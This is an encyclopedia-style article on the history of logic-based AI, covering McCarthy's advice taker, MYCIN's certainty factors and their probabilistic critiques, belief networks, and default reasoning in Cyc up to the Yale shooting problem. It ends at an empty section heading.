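# Logic-based artificial general intelligence: its history and the fudge factors added to its formalisms

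## What logic-based designs promised

A logic-based artificial intelligence program stores its knowledge as statements in a formal language and derives new statements from them by fixed rules. Researchers have pursued this approach since the late 1950s. Many of them wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single program that can solve many kinds of problem rather than only play chess or only diagnose infections. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, placed the majority of ambitious AGI projects in this symbolic tradition. The best known is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s to write down all of common sense in logic. Pei Wang's NARS, a reasoner built around uncertain knowledge, is a later and quite different example.

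Hardly any of these systems used standard logic alone. Their builders added numbers for how strongly to believe a statement, rules that apply unless something blocks them, and methods for choosing which memories to use next. The drawbacks of these additions depend on what the logic offered without them.

### Statements, rules and proof

A formal language begins with atoms, the basic symbols that stand for things, concepts or relations. *Ann*, *desk* and *at* are atoms. Putting them together in a permitted pattern gives a statement, such as at(Ann, desk), which reads "Ann is at the desk". (Logicians call a smallest complete statement of this sort an atomic formula, which is easy to confuse with an atom.)

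A collection of statements that a program starts from is a knowledge base. The four below come from an example that John McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, worked through, with Ann in place of McCarthy's "I":

1. at(Ann, desk)
2. at(desk, home)
3. at(home, county)
4. at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)

The fourth is a general statement. The letters x, y and z are variables that any suitable atom can replace, and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". The whole statement means that anything at a place is also at any larger place containing it.

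To get anything new out of these sentences a program needs an inference rule. McCarthy's choice was a single rule that fills in the variables of a general statement and then applies modus ponens, the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Two applications are enough to show that Ann is in the county:

- Put Ann for x, desk for y and home for z in sentence 4. The left side now matches sentences 1 and 2, so the program may write down sentence 5: at(Ann, home).
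- Put Ann for x, home for y and county for z. The left side matches sentences 5 and 3, so the program may write down sentence 6: at(Ann, county).

That list of steps is a proof. The program matched patterns of symbols and needed no experience of actual desks or counties. A reader who doubts the conclusion can check each line.

### What the formalism guarantees

Logicians distinguish the arguments a system can derive from the arguments that are valid. An argument is valid if no interpretation of its symbols makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A system is sound if every argument its rules can derive is valid, and complete if its rules can derive every valid argument. First-order logic, the standard system with relations, "all" and "some", is both sound and complete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the proofs. Kurt Gödel first proved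 the completeness of first-order logic in his 1929 dissertation.

A sound reasoning machine would never derive a false conclusion from true premises, however long its chain of steps. A complete one could derive every consequence of its knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness as more important, because an incomplete program only misses some truths, while an unsound one can derive falsehoods from true premises.

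Classical logic is also monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes conclusions. If a set of statements T implies B, then T together with any further statement A still implies B. This helps people who build large knowledge bases, because they can add ten thousand facts about shipping without checking whether at(Ann, county) still follows.

All of this concerns the inference steps, and whoever supplies the premises is responsible for whether they are true. When McCarthy presented the example, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that sentence 4 is false if "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", because it would then imply, through a chain of neighbours, that everything is next to everything else. McCarthy answered that "at" stood only for the relation between a place and a sub-place, and that the logic was meant to be "faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed".

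Contradictory premises do more damage than false ones. No interpretation makes a statement and its negation both true, so every argument from such a pair counts as valid, and a complete system can derive any statement from it. Contradictions are easy to check for in four sentences, but much harder to rule out in a few million that many people typed in over many years.

Implementing a calculus in software means fixing the order in which its rules apply. Strictly speaking, this creates a new calculus, and someone has to prove its properties again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) notes that people describe programs as implementing a logic even when the programs are incomplete or unsound.

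### McCarthy's advice taker

At the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field got its name, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved elementary theorems of propositional logic. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) describes it as a way to study how difficult problems are solved. The program worked on statements in logic, but its methods for finding proofs were in its code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* says some logicians had already considered a broader idea, that if first-order inference captures mathematical proof, it might capture thinking in general.

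McCarthy turned that idea into a proposal for a program, the advice taker, which he presented at a symposium at Teddington, England. A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky dates the symposium to November 1958; later writers cite the paper as 1959 or 1960. The advice taker would receive facts and goals as declarative sentences, and a general procedure would deduce what to do. If it deduced a command, it would carry it out. McCarthy said that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences of what it hears and already knows. A user could improve such a program by telling it things, with little idea of how it worked inside. Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, adds another advantage, that outsiders can read and scrutinise what the program knows.

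McCarthy's worked example was a trip to the airport. The speaker is at a desk at home, the car is at home, and both home and the airport are in the county. Further premises state that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, that going somewhere results in being there, and that two achievable steps make an achievable sequence. With the goal want(at(I, airport)), sixteen premises in all lead to the conclusion do(go(desk, car, walking)), and deducing it starts the walk. McCarthy deliberately left out ready-made facts such as "one can drive from my home to the airport" because n known places would require n(n−1)/2 of them, or 499,500 for a thousand places, and nobody memorizes that many.

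McCarthy said that the deduction procedure was the easy part. Any intelligence the program had would lie in choosing which premises to give that procedure. The program should never apply it to everything it knew at once, because that would take too long. The paper doesn't offer a complete method for choosing premises, but it sketches a lookup that starts with anything filed under the specific goal of being at the airport, then tries the broader goal of being somewhere, and then goals in general.

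Bar-Hillel thought this was the decisive question and doubted that any program could divide all the facts in the universe into those relevant to a problem and those not. He also denied that the deduction was sound, since a taxi might be cheaper and the example ignored the time of the flight. McCarthy accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model but held that the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties. Oliver Selfridge, another participant, said that such a program should be judged by whether it worked the way its author wanted, and that logical consistency was irrelevant. Many later additions to logical systems were adopted because they worked the way their authors wanted.

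### Limits known early

One limit on logic-based designs was known before the field began. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved that no such procedure exists, and Alan Turing proved it independently the same year. Turing showed that no general method can tell whether a computing machine will ever halt, and that a decision procedure for logic would provide such a method. The teaching module *Undecidability of First-Order Logic* retraces his argument.

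This result, undecidability, limits the practical value of completeness. If a conclusion follows from the premises, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it does not follow, the search may run forever, and no general method can distinguish a search that will never end from one that is only slow. A machine that has to act must therefore give up at some point, and the logic does not determine when. Restricting the language can help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* lists several fragments of first-order logic that have decision methods, including one in which statements only ascribe properties to single things, though that fragment cannot express a relation like "at".

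Even when a proof exists, finding it can take far too much work. The *Automated Reasoning* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example, in which a program must prove that something is R, given that everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R. The program denies the conclusion and looks for a contradiction by repeatedly combining every pair of statements. Its list grows from 4 lines to 8 to 16, and it finds the contradiction at line 21, after deriving the same statement six times. A program that always works from its most recent result reaches the contradiction at line 8. Research problems need thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, so some strategy of this kind is indispensable.

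Strategies differ in whether they preserve the method's guarantees. Working from the latest result keeps the method complete. Discarding every statement that a more general one covers destroys completeness unless it is restricted, even though it sounds equally harmless. Only a proof about a strategy can settle whether it preserves completeness, and people sometimes knowingly give up completeness for speed.

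The logic-based approach could work very well in mathematics. The theorem prover EQP settled whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean, a question that Alfred Tarski and many students had failed to answer, and it owed much of its success to techniques built in for that kind of algebra. Common sense has no such tidy set of axioms. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) wrote that nobody had made a logical system work with a realistically large set of propositions, and he blamed the logical approach itself rather than any particular formalism. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* reports that a decade of programs using uniform search or logical techniques had proved "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems in large bodies of knowledge. That is strong evidence against uniform search but weaker evidence against logic, because any research programme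 has trouble with scale and efficiency, including Minsky's own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

The remaining limit is that classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. This is a problem because everyday rules have exceptions. McCarthy's premises imply that someone at the car can drive to the airport, and they still imply it after the fact that the battery is flat is added. The rule could require a charged battery, but then it would also have to require an open road, and so on without end. People make such plans while ignoring earthquakes and meteor strikes, and they drop the plan when something goes wrong. Classical logic can't drop the conclusion without also dropping one of the premises that led to it.

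### A test for fudge factors

A fudge factor is a number, cut-off or rule that a builder adds because the system behaves better with it. An addition counts as one if its presence or its value can't be derived using only the formalism's semantics (its account of when each statement is true). Premises fall outside this test because the user of a logic always supplies the facts, so a wrong premise is a mistake about the world, not a fudge factor.

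Undecidability makes some limit on search unavoidable in practice, but nothing in the semantics of first-order logic justifies setting that limit at ten seconds. The semantics doesn't justify the strategy of working from the latest result either, since truth conditions don't depend on which line came last. Yet that strategy preserves completeness. Calling an addition a fudge factor therefore describes only where it came from, and whether it does harm has to be proved separately.

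Whether a choice counts as a fudge factor also depends on which formalism the builder starts from. Belle gives the example of fuzzy logic, where statements can be true to a degree between 0 and 1 and "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, so that 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.4. Multiplying the values would give 0.24. Both rules agree with classical "and" when the only values are 0 and 1, so classical logic provides no basis for choosing between them. A builder who starts from classical logic and picks the minimum because the answers look better has added a fudge factor. The same rule is not an addition if the builder starts from a logic that defines "and" as the minimum, though the choice of that logic still needs a defence.

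The additions fall into three kinds. Some represent degrees of belief, because classical logic has only true and false while evidence varies in strength. These include the certainty factors of MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, fuzzy truth values, and confidence, a second number that measures how much evidence supports the first. Minsky distrusted all such numbers, arguing that "A Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it." Other additions keep statements from contradicting one another. Default rules hold unless something known blocks them, and Cyc's microtheories confine statements to a context. The rest govern the choice of what to compute, the problem McCarthy left open. They include activation levels on items in memory and heuristics for choosing which derivation to try next.

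Critics, most directly the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, argue that such additions to the formalism remove the guarantees that made logic attractive. The systems' builders often deny that the additions are ad hoc.

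## Certainty factors in MYCIN

MYCIN was a program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended drugs to treat them. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s as a specialist tool, not as an attempt at general intelligence. Its main legacy to logic-based AI was the certainty factor, a number between -1 and 1 attached to each rule to show how strongly the rule's evidence supports or opposes its conclusion.

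Certainty factors spread through EMYCIN, a shell that kept MYCIN's inference engine but not its medical knowledge, so that others could add rules for their own subjects. According to Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, certainty factors became the standard way to manage uncertainty in rule-based systems. Van der Gaag, in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, attributes part of their success to how easy they were to compute. Cyc's builders also tried certainty numbers but later rejected them.

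### Why the rules needed numbers

A MYCIN rule has the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis". One rule might be that if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a particular stain) and grows in clumps, then it is *Staphylococcus*. An earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, used rules without numbers to interpret data from mass spectrometry, a method of chemical analysis. Its builders could nest the rules so that contradictory evidence never came up.

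The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, chapter 10 of their book on rule-based expert systems. The program had to keep several diagnoses open at once and let evidence build up for and against each.

The MYCIN team first planned to put a probability on each rule and combine the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, as most medical diagnosis programs already did. The theorem calculates the probability of a hypothesis, such as a disease, given some evidence. It uses the hypothesis's prior probability (its probability before the evidence) and how often the evidence occurs with and without the disease. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, explained why this was hard in practice. Doctors rarely had enough data to estimate these quantities.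 Many programs therefore assumed that separate findings were statistically independent, but a realistic application still needed an unmanageable number of estimates. Programs of the period also commonly assumed that a patient had exactly one disease from a fixed list. The MYCIN team wanted to avoid such assumptions.

MYCIN's developers also wanted to ask the doctors for as little as possible. Some of the group preferred one number per rule to a sounder theory that needed two or more. A doctor who gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.7 must also give its negation a probability of 0.3, whereas a certainty factor of 0.7 implies only that the same evidence counts 0.7 against the negation.

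The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked whether the team was modelling how doctors think or how they ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that made good decisions and that doctors could understand. This is close to the standard Selfridge had proposed for McCarthy's advice taker. Still, Suppes and Buchanan encouraged Shortliffe to define certainty factors formally. He defined them in terms of probability, which gave later critics something precise to check.

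### How the factors combine

The definition starts from two quantities. Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) for its probability afterwards.

- The measure of belief, MB, is (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) if the evidence raises the probability, and 0 otherwise.
- The measure of disbelief, MD, is (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h) if the evidence lowers the probability, and 0 otherwise.
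- The certainty factor is MB − MD.

The measure of belief (MB) is the share of the doubt about a hypothesis that the evidence removes. If a test result raises the probability of an infection from 0.2 to 0.8, it removes 0.6 of the 0.8 that was in doubt, so MB is 0.75. A certainty factor is therefore a change in belief, not the probability that the patient has the infection.

In practice, the doctors gave the factors directly, in answer to questions like "How strongly does this confirm that?" They gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics, so the factor partly reflected the harm of missing it. A low factor could also mean that whoever wrote the rule was unsure of it. Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledged all of this.

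Shortliffe and Buchanan could not derive exact formulas for combining factors from the definition, so they proposed approximate ones:

- If two items support the same hypothesis with factors x and y, their combined support is x + y − xy. Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.95, because the second item removes nine-tenths of the doubt that the first one left.
- Along a chain of rules, the factors multiply. If the evidence supports an intermediate conclusion at 0.5 and a rule leads from there to a diagnosis at 0.8, the diagnosis gets 0.4. If the intermediate conclusion has a negative factor, the rule contributes nothing.
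- If a rule needs several conditions at once, the program uses the smallest of their factors. If any one of several conditions will do, it uses the largest.
- If some items support a hypothesis and others oppose it, the program totals each side separately and subtracts.

Heckerman illustrates how MYCIN handles a rule with several conditions, using a patient who grimaces and clutches their throat. Grimacing supports chest pain with a certainty factor of 0.7, and clutching the throat supports shortness of breath with a factor of 0.9. Another rule says that chest pain and shortness of breath together support a heart attack with a factor of 0.9. Multiplying this by the lower of the two symptoms' factors gives a heart attack a certainty factor of 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

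These formulas can give different results for rules that are equivalent in classical logic. "If A or B or C, then D" is equivalent to three separate rules from A to D, B to D and C to D. Suppose all four rules have a certainty factor of 0.5, and A, B and C are all certain. The single rule gives D a factor of 0.5, while the three rules together give it 0.875. The MYCIN team knew about this and could easily have changed the program to allow "or" in the main condition of a rule, but never did because no clear need arose.

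### The cut-off at 0.2

MYCIN treated a condition as unknown unless its certainty factor was above 0.2. Without this cut-off, very weak evidence for a rule's first condition would have made the program investigate the others, perhaps by asking the doctor more questions, for a conclusion too weak to matter. Buchanan and Shortliffe say that they added the cut-off for pragmatic reasons and that it was not part of the theory. It is a clear fudge factor, since the value 0.2 does not follow from the definition of a certainty factor.

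The cut-off then influenced the factors in MYCIN's rules. When the team plotted these factors, leaving aside conclusions drawn with certainty, they found peaks at 0.8 and 0.2. They interpreted the lower peak as experts choosing the smallest value that would get a conclusion past the cut-off. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, adjusted some rules' factors while looking for a scale that worked with the cut-off and the combining formulas. Once the scale was settled, he responded to poor answers from the program by looking for missing information instead of adjusting individual rules.

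Jerry Wallis later used the 0.2 cut-off to limit search in a related system. If the remaining rules in a chain have factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, their product is 0.196, so the conclusion cannot exceed 0.2 even if the starting evidence is certain, and the program can skip that line of reasoning. But skipping it leaves the intermediate conclusions marked as unknown, and another rule may later use them for a goal they could affect. Wallis therefore proposed storing another number with each conclusion to record how thoroughly the program had investigated it.

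### One opposing rule against many

Subtracting opposition from support had a serious flaw, because one piece of opposing evidence could cancel most of the support from several others. Suppose three pieces of evidence each support a diagnosis at 0.8. The first two give 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.96, and the third brings the total to 0.992. If a fourth opposes the diagnosis at 0.8, the certainty factor falls to 0.992 − 0.8 = 0.192, which is below the cut-off, and the program treats the diagnosis as unknown.

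More supporting evidence would barely have helped, because support can never exceed 1. Buchanan and Shortliffe describe a case in which eight or nine supporting rules give a total of about 0.999. A single opposing rule at 0.8 reduces this to 0.199. They report that this effect occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect inferences.

Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula. The new version divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two measures:

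CF = (MB − MD) / (1 − min(MB, MD))

In the example above this gives 0.192 / 0.2 = 0.96. Two supporting items by themselves give the same value, so the opposing item now cancels one supporting item of equal strength. The change also saved storage, because the program could keep one running factor. Under the old method it had to keep separate totals for belief and disbelief, or its answer would have depended on the order of the evidence. From about 1977 all EMYCIN systems used the revised version.

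Another problem was that many weak rules could add up to near-certainty. Ten rules worth 0.2 each, for example, give 0.89. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought some subjects would need a damping factor to slow this growth, but nobody built one because the problem never became serious for infectious diseases.

### How much the exact numbers mattered

MYCIN performed about as well as specialists in infectious disease, and its builders used this success to justify the assumptions behind certainty factors. Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, wondered how much of the performance depended on the factors' exact values. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this on the ten cases the group had used to evaluate the meningitis rules.

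They rounded every rule's factor to a coarser scale and ran the cases again. On a scale of five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The combining formula was the revised one, and it could still produce values in between. For each case Clancey and Cooper recorded whether MYCIN listed the same organisms as before and whether it recommended the same therapy. Buchanan and Shortliffe report these results:

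| Intervals from 0 to 1 | Same organisms, same therapy | Different organisms, same therapy | Different organisms, different therapy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Even with three intervals, nine of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. The large change came with two intervals, which left only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. A typical weak rule has no effect because 0.2 rounds down to 0, and a typical strong rule becomes certain because 0.8 rounds up to 1.

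Buchanan and Shortliffe concluded that the rules were not fine-tuned and did not need to be. They explained that MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, conditions often held with certainty, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the program seldom had many certainty factors to combine. They added that because one drug treats many different organisms, mistakes in the diagnosis were less likely to affect the therapy.

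Clancey and Cooper's results are good evidence that small errors in the factors did little harm in MYCIN, though ten cases is a small sample. They left the combining formulas unchanged, so their results do not show that the formulas were right. If anything, the results weaken the argument that MYCIN's performance supports the formulas, since a program that rarely depends on its arithmetic can perform well even when the arithmetic is bad.

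### Adams's criticism

Adams showed in 1976 that a substantial part of the certainty-factor model was ordinary probability theory with independence assumed, although Shortliffe and Buchanan had presented it as an alternative to probability. For instance, the formula x + y − xy follows from Bayes' theorem if the pieces of evidence are independent both in the whole population and among the people without the disease. Shortliffe and Buchanan knew that dependence between findings was a problem, and Shortliffe insisted in his thesis on putting dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule. But Adams found a further consequence of assuming independence that they had not noted.

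The independence assumption limits which certainty factors a doctor can consistently assign. For example, a disease might have a prior probability of 1/11 and a finding that supports it with a factor of 0.7. If a second supporting finding is independent of the first, both in the whole population and among people with the disease, its factor can be at most about 0.04. Any higher factor would push the probability of the disease above 1. MYCIN had no feature that warned doctors about such limits or enforced them.

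Adams also showed that certainty factors can rank diagnoses in the wrong order. If the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8, the first is still more probable. But its certainty factor is only 0.5, because the evidence removed half of the small doubt that remained, while the second hypothesis gets 0.75. MYCIN used these factors to decide which hypotheses to act on. Buchanan and Shortliffe accepted that the model might have failed if MYCIN had needed to name the single best diagnosis, but it only had to find a group of leading diagnoses and treat for those.

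Adams thought MYCIN escaped these difficulties because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and warned that the model would do worse in many other fields. Shortliffe had already made several of the same criticisms in an internal memo in January 1976, in which he outlined five alternative models and favoured one that used prior probabilities. The group never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was performing so well without it.

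### Heckerman's result

A deeper problem was that the definition of a certainty factor contradicted the formulas for combining them, as Heckerman (1985) proved in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*. For example, suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, and there are two findings, one with a factor of 0.7 and the other with a factor of -0.5. By the definition, the supporting finding removes 0.7 of the doubt and raises the probability to 0.82, and the opposing finding then halves it to 0.41. In the other order, the probability first falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The combining formulas, however, were supposed to give the same answer in any order.

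Heckerman kept the original requirements for combining evidence and looked for a definition that satisfied them. Any such definition has to depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For independent findings, Bayes' theorem multiplies these ratios.

One of the consistent definitions reproduces van Melle's revised formula exactly. It converts a likelihood ratio of L into a certainty factor of 1 − 1/L if L is at least 1 and L − 1 otherwise. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 5, and −0.8 to a ratio of 1/5. For the three supporting items and one opposing item, the product of the ratios is 5 × 5 × 5 × 1/5 = 25, which gives a certainty factor of 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. Van Melle had changed the formula because the old one gave bad answers, and the replacement was only later found to agree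 with Bayes' theorem under stated assumptions.

The assumptions are demanding, though. All the evidence bearing on a hypothesis must be conditionally independent, meaning that if we already know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece of evidence does not change how likely the others are. The rules must also form a tree, with no piece of evidence linked to the same conclusion by two chains of rules. MYCIN's rules did not form a tree, and its builders had added further ad hoc procedures to handle this.

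The independence condition almost always fails when there are more than two competing hypotheses. Heckerman and Horvitz (1988), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, demonstrate this with three equally likely urns, one holding only white balls, one only black balls, and one an equal mixture. Someone draws balls from one urn, putting each back before drawing the next. If the first ball is black, the probability of the mixed urn does not change, so the factor for "black, therefore mixed" should be 0. If a white ball came out earlier, a black one proves that the urn is mixed, so the factor should be 1. A rule has only one factor, so it cannot represent both cases. MYCIN contained sets of more than two competing hypotheses, so it broke this condition too.

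Clancey had described a similar problem in a March 1976 memo, using three invented rules about rain. A forecast of a 20% chance supported rain at 0.1, many clouds supported it at 0.1, and summer opposed it at 0.9. The original formula combined the three into -0.71. Clancey's judgement was +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are much stronger evidence in a season that is normally dry. The only remedy was to write separate rules for the combinations.

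This matters because people liked rule-based systems for being easy to extend. Heckerman and Horvitz accept that a builder can always add a rule without editing the old ones. The old rules also remain true if all the rules are certain, but if they are uncertain, a new rule may change the correct number for an old one. The MYCIN team had also worried about this. Jan Aikins doubted whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. Yu replied that the older rules, for blood infections, were even more fragile, and that a new rule from an outsider would probably make the program malfunction.

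Heckerman argued that MYCIN's formula for chains of rules has no consistent interpretation. The formula does not account for what follows when an intermediate conclusion is false. Suppose that extroverts tend to do social work and that solo backpacking is evidence against someone being an extrovert. Learning that a person backpacks alone should lower the expectation that they do social work, but MYCIN's formula leaves it unchanged. Heckerman was less critical in a later encyclopedia article, calling the chain formula a close approximation to probability.

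### Belief networks

Belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, eventually replaced certainty factors. In these diagrams, each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow marks a direct influence, usually from cause to effect. Every node has a table giving its probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. By leaving out an arrow, the builder assumes a kind of independence. The builder can therefore choose which independence assumptions to make, whereas MYCIN's formulas applied the same ones to every set of rules.

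Heckerman compares the two methods using a story about a burglar alarm. Dr. Watson, a practical joker, telephones Mr. Holmes to report that the alarm at Holmes's house is sounding. Mrs. Gibbons, who is more reliable, does too. Watson's call supports the alarm with a certainty factor of 0.5 and Gibbons's with 0.9, which combine to 0.95. The rule from the alarm to a burglary has a factor of 0.99, so the burglary gets a factor of 0.94.

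Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and hears on the radio that there has been one. This should make a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. But the rules lead from the newscast to an earthquake, from the earthquake to the alarm, and from the alarm to a burglary, so the newscast counts as further support for a burglary. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't solve the problem, because the new rule would lower the chance of a burglary even if nobody had telephoned, when the newscast should make no difference.

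Heckerman's belief network for the story handles all of these cases. Its tables give a burglary a prior probability of 0.0001. Calculated from these tables, the probability rises to about 0.0016 after the two calls, then falls to about 0.0006 after the newscast. Without the calls, the newscast leaves it at 0.0001.

The same figures show how easy it was to misread a certainty factor. The calls make a burglary about 16 times as likely, and Heckerman's consistent definition turns a ratio of 16 into a factor of 0.94, so the old method had measured the change correctly. But reading 0.94 as the probability of a burglary would overstate that probability by a factor of nearly 600. MYCIN's own definition gives a factor of only 0.0015, because for an improbable hypothesis its formula produces a value close to the final probability. MYCIN's developers relied on this when they argued that prior probabilities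 could be ignored. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* explains that this shortcut fails because, if each rule fixes the final probability regardless of what else is known, no further evidence can change it.

Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, came to accept the case for the newer method of belief networks. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, MYCIN's best-known critic, sets out the limits of certainty factors and recommends belief networks as a promising alternative.

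The change required more numbers. The burglary story with the earthquake needs five certainty factors but twelve probabilities. Without any independence claims, its six statements would need 63 probabilities. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a project begun in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Its builders first tried methods outside probability theory, then returned to probability after experiments and theoretical analysis. The finished system covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features and contained over 14,000 probabilities, some as small as one in a million. MYCIN, which covered a different area of medicine, had about 500 rules.

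Experts had to estimate most of Pathfinder's probabilities, because measuring them would have taken too much time and money. They could estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which doctors are more comfortable doing than estimating how strongly a symptom points to a disease, as MYCIN had required. An expert's estimate can still be wrong, but each probability in a belief network is a premise about the world that someone could in principle check against patient records, and probability theory determines how to combine it with the rest. Exact calculation in large networks could, however, take a lot of computing.

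## Default rules and contexts in Cyc

In 1984, Doug Lenat's Cyc project began to write down everything an ordinary person knows about subjects such as weather, furniture and families. Nobody could have estimated probability tables like Pathfinder's for all of this knowledge. Cyc's builders first attached a certainty number to every statement, much as MYCIN's builders had done with its rules. They later replaced most of the numbers with default rules, divided the statements among thousands of contexts and gave up completeness.

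### Rules with exceptions

Most birds fly, but penguins, ostriches and birds with broken wings do not. If a builder writes the rule "birds fly" in classical logic as "every bird flies", adding a bird that cannot fly produces a contradiction. Nobody can write every exception into the rule. Around 1980, several researchers published logics for rules that usually hold but have exceptions.

Raymond Reiter's default logic adds a new type of inference rule to classical logic. One such default rule says that if x is a bird, and x flying is consistent with everything else the system concludes, then x flies. Given only that Tweety is a bird, the system concludes that Tweety flies. If we add the premises that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, classical logic derives that Tweety does not fly. The default rule then no longer applies, and the earlier conclusion no longer follows, even though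 all the original premises remain.

McCarthy's circumscription gets the same result from the ordinary statement that a bird flies if it is not abnormal. In classical logic, this doesn't imply that a bird named Tweety flies, because Tweety might be abnormal. McCarthy considered only the minimal interpretations of the premises, in which no smaller set of abnormal things would satisfy them. If the premises include only that Tweety is a bird, nothing has to be abnormal, so Tweety flies in every minimal interpretation. If they also include that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, Tweety is abnormal in every interpretation, so the conclusion no longer follows.

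Circumscription makes it easy to see why monotonicity fails. In classical logic, a new premise can only rule out interpretations, so whatever was true in all of them is still true in those that remain. Under circumscription, a new premise may rule out all the minimal interpretations. Others then become minimal, and different things may be true in them.

Defaults can also conflict. Suppose that Quakers are pacifists by default, that Republicans are by default not pacifists, and that Dick is both a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic then allows two sets of conclusions, called extensions. Dick is a pacifist in one and not in the other, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either.

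Applying a default rule is harder than applying modus ponens, because the system has to establish that something does *not* follow from its knowledge base. Church proved that no general procedure can do this in first-order logic. A program that stops searching after a fixed time may therefore apply a default only because it has not yet found the exception.

### The Yale shooting problem

Researchers hoped that defaults would solve the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Painting a table does not move it, change its owner or affect the weather, and listing all such facts for every action would be tedious. It seemed enough to add one default rule, that whatever is true at one moment is still true at the next unless something abnormal happens to it. Hanks and McDermott tested this idea in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame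 Problem* (1986) and returned to it in *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection* (1987). Their example became known as the Yale shooting problem, after the university where they worked.

Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a moment, and then shoots at Fred. The premises state that loading makes the gun loaded and that shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Everything else persists by default. Anyone who reads the story expects Fred to die, but the premises fit two courses of events:

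| Moment | Expected course | Unexpected course |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive |
| After waiting | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| What failed to persist | Fred's being alive | The gun's being loaded |

In the unexpected course, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. That is abnormal, but Fred survives as a result, so the shooting involves no abnormality. Each course has one abnormality, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both courses are minimal. Circumscription therefore implies only that either Fred is dead or the gun became unloaded. Default logic has two extensions. Hanks and McDermott found that each logic they used permitted much weaker inferences than they had intended.

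One repair is to prefer the course of events in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun's unloading would come before Fred's death, so this preference rules out the unloading, and Fred dies. The preference meets the test for a fudge factor, because the idea of minimising abnormality gives no reason to favour late abnormalities over early ones. It also gives bad answers elsewhere. Suppose someone parks a car, leaves it for two nights and comes back to find it gone. The preference implies that the car was stolen on the second night, although the evidence favours neither night.

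*Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) offers another repair, one without defaults. It keeps classical logic and adds premises that list everything that can cause a given kind of change. For the shooting story, one such premise would be that a loaded gun becomes unloaded only if someone fires or unloads it. Waiting does neither, so the gun is still loaded and Fred dies. This is an ordinary proof with all of logic's guarantees, but somebody has to know every possible cause. The paper's subtitle restricts the method to worlds with fully specified actions.

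### Answer set programming

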